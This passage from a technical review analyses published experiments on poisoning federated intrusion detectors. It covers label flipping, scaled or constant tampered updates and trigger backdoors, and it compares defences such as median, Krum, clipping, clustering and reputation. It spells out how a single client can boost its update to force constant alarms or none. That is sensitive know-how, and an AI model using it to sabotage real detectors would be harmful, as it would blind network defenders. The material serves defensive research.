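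A calculation from the logistic loss, which is not from their papers, shows how much the training settings could matter. Suppose eight clients have the same kind of benign traffic and equal weights, and one of them labels all of it as attacks. In each round, an honest client takes $s_h$ small training steps and the malicious client takes $s_m$. The attack probability $p$ settles where their effects cancel out:

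$$7\,s_h\,p=s_m(1-p)\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{s_m}{7s_h+s_m}$$

If all clients take the same number of steps, $p$ is 0.125, as before. If the malicious client takes ten times as many steps as each honest client, $p$ is 10/17, or 0.59, and the detector flags this traffic at a threshold of 0.5. If each honest client takes ten times as many steps as the malicious one, $p$ is 0.014.

A client can take more steps than the others without breaking any rules. With the same batch size and number of passes, a client with ten times as many flows as each other client takes ten times as many steps. FedAvg also gives it ten times the weight, so $p$ rises to 100/107, or 0.93, although the client has only 59% of the flows. This calculation does not hold when the steps are large or the clients train to completion.

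*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* reports a similar dependence for backdoors. Well-chosen learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of local passes for the honest clients can make backdoors much less effective, whatever settings the malicious clients use. According to the paper, security researchers often choose the honest clients' settings ad hoc, which makes attacks look stronger and defences weaker. The paper concerns federated learning in general, but the same problem could affect experiments with flipped labels.

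The harm also depends on the attacker's settings. Merzouk (2024) measured how four parameters of a poisoning attack change its effectiveness and stealth against federated intrusion detectors. A single percentage for the harm from label flipping therefore applies to only one combination of choices by attackers and honest clients.

### A forest that outvotes the attacker

Muallem and colleagues found the smallest effect in an experiment with three clients and CICIDS2017, a public dataset of benign traffic and attacks such as denial of service and password guessing. They gave one client 60% of the examples of each attack type and shared out the other 40%. Attacks made up at least 10% of every client's traffic.

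Each client trained a random forest of 100 decision trees, which classify a flow by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about its features. The server didn't average any parameters, although one of the paper's tables calls the method FedAvg. It put all 300 trees into a single forest and let them decide by majority vote. One client flipped a random share of its labels, with these results on a shared test set:

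| Share of the malicious client's labels flipped | Accuracy of the global forest | Accuracy of the malicious client's own forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| 40% | 99.94% | 97.65% |
| 60% | 99.96% | 84.33% |

The global forest hardly changed because the 200 honest trees could outvote the 100 poisoned ones. A false alarm needs more than 150 of the 300 votes, so even if every poisoned tree flags a benign flow, more than 50 honest trees must flag it too. Muallem and colleagues acknowledge that this protection comes from the voting. They expect measurable harm under FedAvg and plan to test it with a model whose parameters the server can average.

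The earlier formula shows roughly what such a test might find. If benign traffic is spread evenly across clients and one client in three flips 60% of its labels, clearly benign traffic gets an attack probability of 0.6/3, or 0.2. That causes a false alarm at a threshold of 0.1 but not at 0.5. The forest is similarly vulnerable if operators set it to raise an alarm when 30% of the trees vote for one, because the 100 poisoned trees are enough.

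Voting and averaging could differ more for an attack type that the malicious client has recorded more often than the other clients have. If that client has 60% of the examples and labels them all benign, the formula gives the attack a probability of 0.4. A neural network trained by averaging could then miss it at a threshold of 0.5. In the forest, the two honest clients still have 200 votes, and their trees may recognise the attack from their own examples.

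Muallem and colleagues report a false alarm rate of zero, to four decimal places, for each client's own forest without an attack, but they give no rate for the poisoned runs. The global forest's accuracy changed so little that the attack probably added few false alarms. Accuracy and F1 were almost equal, which suggests that about half the test traffic was benign. If every additional error was a false alarm, the false alarm rate would have risen by about 0.04 percentage points, or 400 more false alarms a day on a network with a million daily flows. Even the change in accuracy may be due to chance, because the researchers ran the experiment only once and accuracy was back at its starting value when the client flipped 60% of its labels.

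The malicious client's own forest lost far more accuracy. Before the poisoning, it missed 0.16% of the attacks in that client's test data, raised almost no false alarms and misclassified 0.11% of all flows. Attacks must therefore have made up roughly 69% of the test flows, since 0.11/0.16 is 0.69. The client's training data probably had a similar mix, even though attacks are only about a fifth of CICIDS2017 as a whole, so most of the flipped labels probably changed from attack to benign.

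However, the accuracy of 84.33% is hard to explain. If a client flips a random 60% of its labels, most of its benign flows are labeled "attack" and most of its attacks are labeled "benign". A forest trained on those labels should have an accuracy below 50%. The experiment may have used fewer flipped labels than reported, or a different pattern of flipping.

Muallem and colleagues suggest that the server could use this loss of accuracy to identify the attacker. It would test every client's model on the same validation data and would notice the malicious client once it flipped at least 40% of its labels. Busnel and Lavaur consider such tests often impractical when clients have different traffic, because the server can't build a representative test set without knowing what traffic each client has.

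### An accuracy of 4% after flipping 1% of the labels

Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning Under Attack*, report far more damage from far fewer flipped labels. They used two public network traffic datasets, CIC and UNSW, with about a million samples each. Two clients trained a neural network with two hidden layers, and the server combined their models using FedAvg. One client flipped between 1% and 25% of its labels.

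The researchers probably flipped labels in both directions, because they describe changing benign labels to malicious and vice versa. Their statement that they flipped the labels of "benign data" is ambiguous, because they use "benign" both for harmless traffic and for data that nobody has poisoned.

They measured the accuracy of the global model on correctly labelled test data. They also report each client's loss at the end of training, and the table below gives it for the client that flipped its labels:

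| Share of that client's labels flipped | CIC: loss | CIC: global accuracy | UNSW: loss | UNSW: global accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.641 | 96.8% | 0.679 | 80.3% |
| 1% | 0.735 | 4.3% | 0.679 | 85.5% |
| 2% | 0.722 | 5.4% | 0.731 | 9.5% |
| 3% | 0.638 | 96.8% | 0.727 | 10.0% |
| 4% | 0.672 | 94.9% | 0.673 | 80.7% |
| 5% | 0.680 | 77.4% | 0.704 | 28.2% |
| 7% | 0.708 | 12.6% | 0.678 | 82.5% |
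| 10% | 0.746 | 3.2% | 0.671 | 88.2% |
| 15% | 0.713 | 4.5% | 0.685 | 67.9% |
| 20% | 0.708 | 12.8% | 0.703 | 18.0% |
| 25% | 0.674 | 92.0% | 0.686 | 71.0% |

Flipping more labels did not consistently cause more harm. On CIC, accuracy collapsed when the client flipped 1% of its labels, recovered completely at 3%, collapsed again at 7%, and was back above 90% at 25%. On UNSW, the detector did better with 10% of the client's labels flipped than with none.

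The losses suggest that flipped labels were not the main cause. A network that gives both classes a probability of 50% for every flow has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. The untampered network's loss on CIC was 0.641, which corresponds to a typical probability of only about 53% for the correct label. In all 22 runs, accuracy was above 65% when the loss in the table was below 0.693, and below 30% when the loss was higher.

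These networks had apparently learned very little, so most flows had probabilities close to 0.5. A small change in the parameters could move nearly all of them across the threshold. Flipping 1% of one client's labels changed about 4,200 labels out of 839,000, or 0.5%, which should hardly affect a well-trained detector. The researchers also used a random learning rate, so the runs may have differed in more than the number of flipped labels.

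Accuracy collapsed similarly in a separate attack, in which the client corrupted the values of one traffic feature. It fell to 4.9% on CIC with 3% of the values corrupted, and to 9.5% on UNSW with 4% corrupted. Accuracy was much higher on both datasets when the client corrupted 25% of the values.

Some of these models probably predicted the same class for every sample. On CIC, accuracy was 96.80% without poisoning, with 3% of the labels flipped, and with 25% of the feature values corrupted, but it was 3.20% with 10% of the labels flipped. The two accuracies add up to exactly 100%, which would happen if 96.8% of the test samples belonged to one class and the network predicted that class for every sample in the first three cases and the other class in the fourth.

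An accuracy of 3.2% would mean that the detector flagged everything if benign traffic was the common class, or nothing if attacks were. The accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

Nowroozi and colleagues nevertheless call the label-flipping attack a failure, because they define success partly as stealth and a server would easily detect a drop in accuracy from 97% to 4%. They also report an attack success rate, which is the accuracy of the same global model on the test data after they have flipped every test label. This rate is therefore roughly one minus the ordinary accuracy. With 1% of the labels flipped on CIC, the accuracy was 4.3% and the attack success rate was 95.6%.

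They count an attack as successful if both figures are at least 40%. The two add up to about 100%, so label flipping can succeed by this standard only if it leaves the detector's accuracy between about 40% and 60%. An attack that made the detector flag all benign traffic would usually count as a failure.

In the journal version of *Federated Learning Under Attack*, Nowroozi (2025) concludes that label flipping does not significantly affect the server's accuracy because the server can easily detect it. This contradicts the preprint, where the global model's accuracy often fell below 15%. The explanation is also odd, because a server that monitors accuracy would have the most trouble detecting an attack that left accuracy unchanged. The preprint's results don't support either conclusion, because its detector was close to guessing even before the attack.

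### What an accuracy of 84.3% could mean

*Dependable federated learning for IoT intrusion detection* (2023) also tested label flipping on CICIDS2017. The federated detector's accuracy was 84.3% under attack, and a defence that identified and removed anomalous clients raised it to 97.1%. The 84.3% is the global model's accuracy, while the nearly identical 84.33% reported by Muallem and colleagues is for the malicious client's own model.

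An accuracy of 84.3% is compatible with very different detectors. Suppose that a fifth of the test flows were attacks, as in the dataset as a whole. The table shows the two extremes for each accuracy and applies the resulting error rates to a network with a million flows a day, 1,000 of them attacks:

| Accuracy | If all errors were | Error rate for that class | Missed intrusions per day | False alarms per day |
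|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84.3% | missed intrusions | 78.5% of attacks | 785 | 0 |
| 84.3% | false alarms | 19.6% of benign flows | 0 | about 196,000 |
| 97.1% | missed intrusions | 14.5% of attacks | 145 | 0 |
| 97.1% | false alarms | 3.6% of benign flows | 0 | about 36,000 |

The true figures could lie anywhere between these extremes. Even with accuracy back up to 97.1%, the detector might produce far more false alarms than anyone could investigate.

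Elmahfoud, El Hajla and colleagues (2025) report in *Label flipping attacks in hierarchical federated learning for intrusion detection in IoT* that the attack lowered accuracy by 10.53% and also lowered recall, mainly in the classes it targeted. The lower recall means more false alarms only if benign traffic was one of those classes.

In hierarchical federated learning, intermediate servers combine the updates of groups of clients, and a central server then combines the results. This can change how much influence a malicious client has. If both steps weight by the number of samples, the outcome is the same as with a single weighted average. But if the central server gives ten groups equal weight, an attacker would have more influence in a small group. A client in a group of two has 5% of the total weight, compared with 0.5% in a group of twenty.

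Random flips may also do less harm than a skilled attacker could. In the *Adapt-LFA* attack, the malicious client uses gradients to choose the label flips that should cause the most classification errors. An attacker who wanted false alarms could apply the same idea to benign flows alone. But the flips with the largest gradients tend to be on clearly benign flows, which are furthest from the alarm threshold, so they would not necessarily cause the most false alarms.

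*Federated Learning in Adversarial Environments* (2024) describes a federated intrusion detector running on small Raspberry Pi and Nvidia Jetson computers rather than simulated clients. The researchers tested it with attacks on both the data and the model, and concluded that federated learning remains vulnerable.

### Why the results differ

The number of flipped labels explains little of the difference in harm between experiments. In the experiment by Muallem and colleagues, one of three clients was malicious. It flipped up to 20% of all training labels, assuming the clients had similar amounts of data, and the global detector barely changed. In the experiment by Nowroozi and colleagues, flipping 0.5% of all training labels coincided with a fall in accuracy to 4%. This difference is probably due mostly to the type of model and how well it had learned. The first detector was an accurate forest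 that decided by vote, while the second was a neural network that gave most flows a probability near 50%.

The way researchers divide the data among clients should matter too, but comparing these studies doesn't isolate its effect because they also differ in other ways. Muallem and colleagues say that the 2023 study on CICIDS2017 assumed clients with similar traffic, whereas their own clients had different mixes of attacks. Uneven data should make label flipping more harmful, yet their detector lost almost no accuracy, while the 2023 study's detector reached only 84.3%. Voting may again be the reason, and the two studies may also have had different shares of malicious clients.

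Researchers can also reach different conclusions because they measure different things. If success requires stealth, for example, an attack that ruins the detector but is noticed counts as a failure. *WeiDetect* (2025) reports F1 and recall for the class whose labels the attacker flipped, which gives the false alarm rate when that class is benign traffic. In the FedMADE experiments by Sun and colleagues, the detector lost accuracy on whichever class had its labels flipped, which also shows the direction of the errors.

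## Which attack does more damage to the same detector?

When the server uses plain averaging, a tampered update usually does more damage than flipped labels, and one malicious client can be enough to ruin the detector. Flipped labels can do more damage when the server uses robust aggregation, or when the attackers don't enlarge their updates.

### One detector, three attacks

Rey and colleagues ran the clearest early comparison, using their classifier with eight clients and data that were 95% benign. Up to three clients were malicious, and all used the same attack: flipping all labels, reversing the training (the gradient factor attack) or erasing the global model (the model cancelling attack). They ran each setting 45 times, leaving each of the nine devices out of the training in five runs.

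With only honest clients, plain averaging gave a higher F1 than any robust rule. A single client using either update attack consistently made the plainly averaged detector give the same prediction for every input. Flipped labels did much less damage. Rey and colleagues say that plain averaging withstood them better than the robust rules did. The best of those rules still had an average F1 of 90% with one client flipping labels, so the plainly averaged detector probably scored at least that.

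F1 also shows whether an update attack made the detector flag everything or nothing, because F1 is about 10% in the first case and 0% in the second. If every run ends in one of these two states, an average of 5% means about half of the runs ended with the detector flagging everything. Rey and colleagues mention both states but don't say how many runs ended in each.

### Why flipped labels lose force

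The two attacks differed in strength by design. Rey and colleagues scaled the gradient factor to the number of attackers, using −15 when one client in eight was malicious, while a client with flipped labels took ordinary training steps. The difference in update size only partly explains the difference in damage.

If all eight clients have the same benign flow, with an attack probability of $p$, the seven honest clients lower its score with a combined push of $7p$ and one flipped label raises it with a push of $1-p$. A gradient factor of −15 turns the eighth client's push into $15p$ upwards:

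| Attack probability $p$ | Seven honest clients push down | One flipped label pushes up | One reversed gradient pushes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 1.875 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 6.3 | 0.1 | 13.5 |

At low probabilities, the flipped label pushes harder than the reversed gradient, but the honest clients stop it at a probability of 0.125. They can't stop the reversed gradient, because it grows with the error and is always about twice as strong as their correction. The table covers only a single flow. Across a whole detector, reversed training can also end with nothing flagged.

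### The same attacks under robust rules

Rey and colleagues repeated the attacks against two robust aggregation rules. For each parameter, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle value among the clients, and the trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values before averaging.

The median did best overall, but it was unreliable:

| Attack under the median | Malicious clients | Average F1 | Lowest F1 in 45 runs |
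|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping all labels | 1 | 90% | 0% |
| Model cancelling | 1 | 92% | 0% |
| Flipping all labels | 3 | about 14% | not stated |

With an average of 90%, at most four runs can have scored zero, and with an average of 92%, at most three. Most federations with one attacker would therefore have had a usable detector, but a few would have had a useless one. With three label flippers, most detectors must have been close to useless.

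The trimmed mean failed when there were more attackers than values dropped from each end, most clearly under model cancelling. Even with a single label flipper, its F1 fell to 0% in at least one run. With eight clients, the median is the same as a trimmed mean that drops three values from each end, so it was the only rule tested that could discard three attackers' values.

Averaging does better against flipped labels probably because honest clients with different devices send different updates. Suppose five honest clients want to change a parameter by 0.5 on average, and three attackers want to lower it. The attackers' changes are small if they come from flipped labels and can be any size if they come from tampered updates:

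| Honest clients' changes | Each attacker's change | Plain average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| −0.2, 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.125 | −0.1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −50 | −18.4 | 0.5 |
| −0.2, 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 | −50 | −18.4 | −0.1 |

The median ignores the attackers when the honest clients agree. When they disagree, the three attackers shift the median to the two honest clients closest to them, which moves the parameter in the wrong direction. The plain average still moves it in the right direction because it includes the client whose update is 1.5, but it has no protection against an attacker who sends −50.

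This fits the proof by Peng and colleagues that plain averaging can withstand flipped labels better than robust rules when client data are uneven enough. Another result from Rey and colleagues is also consistent with it. Before trimming two values from each end, they replaced each client's model with the average of two randomly chosen models, which makes the models more alike. This helped slightly with two or three label flippers, but most of the time it made the rule about as weak as trimming only one value.

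The example doesn't explain why the median sometimes failed against a single model canceller. The canceller's extreme value moves the median only slightly towards zero each round. But clients sent their models after every batch of 64 packets, so training took thousands of rounds, and these small shifts may have added up.

### What F1 leaves open

Besides testing label flipping only on both classes at once, Rey and colleagues report no false alarm rate under attack. F1 can't replace it, because the same score can come from false alarms or from missed intrusions. With 5% attacks in the test data, the two extremes are:

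| F1 | False alarm rate if the detector catches every attack | Detection rate if it raises no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 0.9% | 85% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 82% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 33% |
| 14% | 65% | 8% |

These figures describe single detectors, whereas an average over 45 runs may combine good detectors with ruined ones.

An F1 of 0% is even less informative, because it means only that the detector caught no attacks. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0%, and so does one that flags all benign traffic and misses every attack. Flipping all labels is meant to produce the second kind of detector, so the runs that scored 0% under that attack could have had any false alarm rate from 0% to 100%.

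The experiment was also small, and the results depended so much on which clients were malicious that the average F1 was sometimes higher with more attackers. Rey and colleagues attacked the classifier at only one class balance, although the balance affects whether a ruined detector flags everything or nothing.

### Measured false alarms

Thein and colleagues filled several of these gaps in 2024 with a larger comparison, also on N-BaIoT. They used 20 clients, six of them malicious, and separately tested flipping benign labels to attack, attack labels to benign, and all labels. They also tested two update attacks. In the scaling attack, malicious clients multiplied their update by −1. In the same-value attack, the clients skipped training and set every value they sent to −3.

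Each attack was tested with the data split among clients in three ways. In the first, every client had equal amounts of benign and attack traffic. In the second, a random procedure made the class balance extremely uneven between clients. In the third, half of the clients had only benign traffic.

For benign-to-attack flipping, their "attack success rate" is the share of benign test traffic that the detector flagged, which is the false alarm rate. The other rates below follow from their accuracy and F1 scores and the 47% share of attacks in the test data. Each cell gives the false alarm rate under plain averaging, then the share of attacks that the detector missed:

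| Attack by six of 20 clients | Even data | Randomly uneven data | Half the clients benign only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | under 2%, about 2% or less | under 2%, under 2% | 1–2%, about 3% |
| Benign-to-attack flipping | 2.0%, 0% | 2.7%, 0% | 8.1%, 0.1% |
| Attack-to-benign flipping | 0.4%, 13.9% | 0.6%, 14.6% | 0.2%, 50.5% |
| Flipping all labels | 0.4%, 15.1% | 17.4%, 14.9% | 0.8%, 47.0% |
| Scaling by −1 | 0.4%, 11.2% | 100%, 0% | 0.3%, 69.5% |
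| Same value | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |

Benign-to-attack flipping raised false alarms and caused almost no missed intrusions, as the calculation from the logistic loss predicts. When the data was divided evenly, the false alarm rate rose very slightly, also as predicted, because the attackers supplied only 30% of the benign traffic. In the third division, the rate rose from between 1% and 2% to 8.1%. On a network with a million flows a day, that would mean about 81,000 daily false alarms instead of 10,000 to 20,000.

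Measured by accuracy, benign-to-attack flipping was the mildest of the five attacks in all three divisions. In the third division, accuracy was 96% under this attack and 76% under attack-to-benign flipping, but attack-to-benign flipping produced a false alarm rate of only 0.2%. Which of the two did more damage depends on whether operators consider it worse to miss half of all intrusions or to receive tens of thousands of extra alarms, which could also hide intrusions.

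The detector may have missed a large share of attacks in that division because wrong labels outnumbered correct ones in the attack traffic. Only half of the clients had any attack traffic, so six malicious clients could have held up to 60% of it.

The same-value attack was the most damaging everywhere. An attacker who ruins a detector this way doesn't necessarily choose which kind of error it makes, since the same tampering produced constant alarms in two divisions and no alarms at all in the third. Thein and colleagues describe the first outcome as continuous false alarms.

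### Where flipped labels do more damage

Flipped labels sometimes did more damage than the scaling attack. With even data, the detector was 94.5% accurate under the scaling attack, compared with 93.3% under attack-to-benign flipping and 92.7% when all labels were flipped. A factor of −1 is too weak to reverse the training when 14 of 20 clients are honest, because the combined step is still (14 − 6) / 20, or 40% of a normal one. By Rey and colleagues' formula, six attackers among 20 would need a factor of about −5.7.

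With randomly uneven data, however, the same factor made the detector flag everything. When honest clients have different traffic, their updates partly cancel each other out, so six clients sending opposing updates can have a disproportionately large effect.

Robust aggregation rules can also reverse the order, so that data poisoning does more damage than some update poisoning attacks. With randomly uneven data, flipping benign labels to attack gave the detector a false alarm rate of 100% under both the median and the trimmed mean, compared with 2.7% under plain averaging. The same-value attack, which poisons updates, did less harm under these two rules, with an accuracy of 74% under the median and 95% under the trimmed mean. But the scaling attack, which also poisons updates, still made the detector flag everything under both rules.

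The constant alarms could have occurred because most clients pushed the model towards flagging everything. Many honest clients in that division probably had mostly attack traffic, which has this effect. If seven of the 14 honest clients did, they and the six attackers would have made up 13 of the 20 clients, a majority that would determine the median. In the other two divisions, benign-to-attack flipping left the false alarm rate at about 2% or less under both rules.

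For flipping all labels, the attack that Rey and colleagues also tested, the accuracy figures show how much the best rule depends on the data:

| Rule, with six of 20 clients flipping all labels | Even data | Randomly uneven data | Half the clients benign only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 92.7% | 83.8% | 77.4% |
| Median | 98.0% | 47.1% | 64.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 97.9% | 97.2% | 70.8% |

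Both robust rules beat plain averaging when the clients had similar data, but the median did much worse than plain averaging when their data differed. This supports the explanation for the earlier result, although the trimmed mean's 97.2% is an exception. Thein and colleagues don't report how much their results varied between runs. Given the variation Rey and colleagues saw, the 97.2% could be partly luck.

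*FedSecure* (Alkazaz, 2026) also tested both kinds of attack on one detector, using label flipping, backdoors and updates with random noise, with up to 40% malicious clients. Its main comparison is between defences, so it doesn't rank the attacks.

### One attacker or a fifth of the clients

Rey and colleagues argue that their results should carry over to much larger federations, because one to three attackers among eight clients is already a large share. This is reasonable for flipped labels, whose effect depends mainly on the attackers' share of the data. One label flipper among 10,000 similar clients would have almost no effect. But the argument understates the risk of update poisoning under plain averaging, because one client among those 10,000 could still reverse the training by multiplying its gradient by −19,999.

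A chapter of *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection* (Merzouk, 2024), first published in 2023, provides evidence on how the attackers' share matters. It covers only backdoors planted through data poisoning, so it isn't enough on its own to rank the two attacks. Malicious clients set one feature of their traffic to an unusually high value, the trigger, and labelled that traffic benign so that the detector would miss any later attack with the trigger.

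Merzouk divided UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of network traffic, into small parts of 82 training examples and ran each setting 100 times with 10 to 500 clients. The share of triggered attacks that got through depended on the proportion of malicious clients and hardly at all on the size of the federation:

| Malicious clients | Triggered attacks passed, 20 clients | Triggered attacks passed, 500 clients |
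|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62.9% | 65.0% |
| 20% | 96.1% | 99.97% |

Some of this success may come from the trigger rather than the poisoning. In a separate test with ten clients and a different trigger, more than 64% of triggered attacks evaded an unpoisoned detector because the trigger made them look benign. With one malicious client, 99.99% evaded detection.

Success also depended on which feature was used as the trigger, with averages ranging from 17% to almost 100% when one client in ten was malicious. Six weak triggers used together worked about as well as one strong one. The attacks also lowered accuracy on ordinary traffic by about 4 to 6 percentage points when 40% of clients were malicious, but Merzouk doesn't say whether the extra errors were false alarms.

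For a backdoor that is almost certain to work, a data poisoner would thus need to control about 100 of 500 clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only one client and one round when they boosted the update, although their tasks were image classification and word prediction. Merzouk left out boosting because it would require full control of the client's device and a way around its software signature checks.

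## Which defences hold false alarms down, and at what cost?

A server can stop a single tampered update from causing constant alarms by limiting the size of updates or using a robust aggregation rule. Flipped labels are harder to stop because they produce updates of ordinary size. Defences that filter out these updates can also filter out those from honest clients with unusual traffic, which may cause false alarms too. Recent tests on network traffic mostly report F1 or accuracy, so they give little direct evidence of how many false alarms a defence prevents.

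### The same eight updates under each rule

Suppose a linear detector has a weight for large transfers at night. The higher the weight, the more strongly such a transfer counts as a sign of an attack. Eight clients send changes to this weight:

- Six ordinary clients send −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.3.
- An honest client that makes nightly backups sends −0.8, because its data show that large transfers can be harmless.
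- A malicious client sends +0.6 if it has flipped benign labels to attack, or +40 if it tampers with its update.

The seven honest clients alone would lower the weight by 0.114, and the detector would raise fewer false alarms about backups. The numbers are invented, and a real update has thousands of values, but they show how the defences differ:

| Rule | Change in the weight, flipped labels (+0.6) | Change in the weight, tampered update (+40) |
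|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | −0.025 | +4.9 |
| Median | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value from each end | 0 | 0 |
| Krum | 0 | 0 |
| Clipping to a size of 1 | −0.025 | +0.025 |
| Clustering into two groups | +0.086 | −0.114 |
| Validation scores, dropping the lowest client | −0.114 or +0.086 | −0.114 |
| Reputation, after many similar rounds | −0.005 | −0.113 |

The coordinate-wise median sorts the eight values and averages the middle two, −0.1 and 0. An attacker gains nothing by sending +40 instead of +0.6, because either would be the highest value. The median is therefore a good defence against tampered updates from a minority of clients. It is risky when clients have very different traffic, as in one of Thein and colleagues' tests, where it led to constant alarms.

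The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values, here those of the malicious client and the backup client, and averages the other six. It is suited to defending against the same attacks as the median, as long as the server drops at least as many values from each end as there are attackers. Rey and colleagues saw it fail when attackers outnumbered the values dropped from each end.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, uses a single client's update and discards the rest. The server assumes a maximum number of attackers, $f$. It scores each of the $K$ updates by adding up the squared distances to the $K-f-2$ nearest other updates, and it chooses the update with the lowest score. With eight clients and one assumed attacker, it counts five neighbours. The update of 0 has the lowest score, 3 × 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.16. The flipped-label update scores 1.68 and the backup client's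 update scores 2.79, so by this measure the honest backup client looks more suspicious than the attacker.

Krum is suited to defending against a few attackers whose updates lie far from a tight group of honest ones. Its guarantee requires $K>2f+2$ for $K$ clients and $f$ attackers, so with eight clients it covers at most two attackers. The Multi-Krum variant averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, which discards less of the honest clients' training.

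Clipping limits the size of each update. If an update $u$ is longer than a limit $C$, the server shrinks it to that length and keeps its direction:

$$u\leftarrow u\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\|u\|}\right)$$

With a limit of 1, the tampered update shrinks from +40 to +1 and the average changes by only 0.025. Clipping therefore works well against boosted updates, such as those in model replacement. It does not reduce the effect of the flipped labels, because an update of +0.6 is within the limit. Lowering the limit to 0.5 would shrink the attacker's update slightly, but it would shrink the backup client's update more. An update multiplied by −1 also passes, because it is the same size as the honest original. Some systems add random noise after clipping, but this combination caused false alarms when Nguyen and colleagues tried it on DÏoT.

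Clustering groups similar updates, and the server averages only the largest group. In the example, the server chooses the two groups with the least internal spread. With the tampered update, this puts +40 in a group of its own, and the average of the rest is exactly the honest average. With flipped labels, the backup client ends up alone and the attacker stays with the other six. The weight then rises by 0.086, so the defence makes false alarms about backups more likely. Clustering works best when malicious updates resemble each other and differ clearly from the honest ones.

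An early defence for federated intrusion detection, from 2023, also used clustering. According to *WeiDetect*, the server scored clients by their loss and dataset size, then used Manhattan distances (sums of absolute differences) and clustering to find the anomalous ones. This defence raised accuracy on CICIDS2017 from 84.3% to 97.1% under label flipping, but accuracy alone doesn't show how many false alarms remained.

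### Testing each client's model on validation data

A server with its own labelled traffic can test each client's model before averaging. This works better against flipped labels than limiting the size of updates, because a model trained on flipped labels makes errors even if its update looks ordinary. Testing should also expose a badly tampered model, but it is weaker against backdoors because the server's traffic is unlikely to contain the attacker's chosen inputs.

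The defence in *WeiDetect* works in three steps. The server calculates the F1 score $V_i$ of each client's model on its validation data. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a curve often used to model failure times, to all the scores. Finally, it gives each client the value

$$F(V_i)=1-e^{-(V_i/\lambda)^\beta}$$

and averages the models of the $\mathcal{T}$ clients with the highest values. Here $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the scale and shape of the fitted curve.

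Since $F$ always rises with $V_i$, this ranking is the same as ranking by F1, so the Weibull curve does not change which clients the server keeps. The curve would matter only if the server used it to set a cut-off instead of keeping a fixed number of clients.

The researchers criticise Krum for needing to know the number of attackers in advance, but their own method has much the same problem, because choosing how many clients to keep also requires some idea of how many are malicious. In their tests, three of the 20 clients were malicious. Keeping 17 could retain every honest client, but keeping ten would discard at least seven of them in every round.

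They gave the clients uneven data and had the malicious ones flip between 10% and 50% of their samples' labels. These are the F1 scores when the attackers flipped the labels of one class at the 50% level:

| Defence | CIC-Darknet2020 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 76.3% | 93.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 76.7% | 92.1% |
| Median | 72.3% | 92.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 73.0% | 86.8% |
| FLAME (clustering and clipping) | 72.5% | 94.2% |
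| WeiDetect | 88.7% | 94.3% |

WeiDetect did much better than the other defences on CIC-Darknet2020 and slightly better on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The difference was larger for the class whose labels the attackers had flipped. On CIC-Darknet2020, models trained with the other defences recognised none of that class, while WeiDetect's model recognised 73%. Such a loss may barely change overall F1. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Krum's F1 fell by only 0.2 points as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 50%, but its recall for the targeted class fell from about 86% to about 14%.

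These recall figures come from tests that could not produce a false alarm in the usual sense. The researchers' selection from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 contains eight types of attack and no benign traffic, and CIC-Darknet2020 sorts connections by whether they use Tor or a VPN, tools that hide a user's identity or location. The attackers also poisoned only data, so the results don't cover tampered updates.

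The choice of validation data could also hide false alarms. The researchers kept only samples that a model classified correctly with more than 90% confidence. This excludes traffic near the alarm threshold, where flipped labels should cause the first new false alarms, and probably much unusual but harmless traffic too. In the example with eight updates, a validation set without backups could give the backup client's model the lowest score, because that model would miss some data thefts that look like backups. The server would then discard the honest client and keep the attacker.

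Collecting enough validation data may be difficult. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, WeiDetect needed at least 90% of the validation set to do better than the other defences. Busnel and Lavaur's doubts about representative test sets also apply to validation sets.

### Reputation and trust scores

A server can also judge clients by their behaviour over several rounds. Anley, Genovese and colleagues (2025), in *FLIFRA*, combine a reputation score on the server with a filter on each client. The server takes the coordinate-wise median $U_m$ of all updates and scores client $i$ by the distance of its update $U_i$ from that median, relative to the largest distance in the round:

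$$S_i=1-\frac{\|U_i-U_m\|}{\max_j\|U_j-U_m\|}$$

It then mixes this score with the client's previous reputation $R_i$:

$$R_i\leftarrow\alpha R_i+(1-\alpha)S_i$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines how long past behaviour counts. Clients below a minimum reputation get no weight, and the server weights the others by reputation.

In the example with flipped labels, the median is −0.05. The honest backup client is 0.75 away from it and the malicious client is 0.65 away, so they score 0 and 0.13. If every round looked like this, their reputations would approach those values, and the backup client would have less influence than the malicious one.

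By this formula, the client furthest from the median always scores 0, even if nobody is malicious. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, an honest client that starts with a reputation of 1 and is furthest away in every round falls below 0.5 after seven rounds. An attacker who sends an extreme update raises the other clients' scores. When the malicious client sends +40, every other client scores at least 0.98, so a crude attacker could keep a more careful attacker's score high.

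Reputation works well against clients that misbehave in round after round, but poorly against a client that behaves well until it sends one boosted update. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, a malicious client's reputation would drop only from 1 to 0.9 in the round when it sends +40. Unless the minimum reputation is above 0.9, the weight would still rise by about 4.5, almost as much as under plain averaging. A limit on update size would prevent this, so the two defences work better together.

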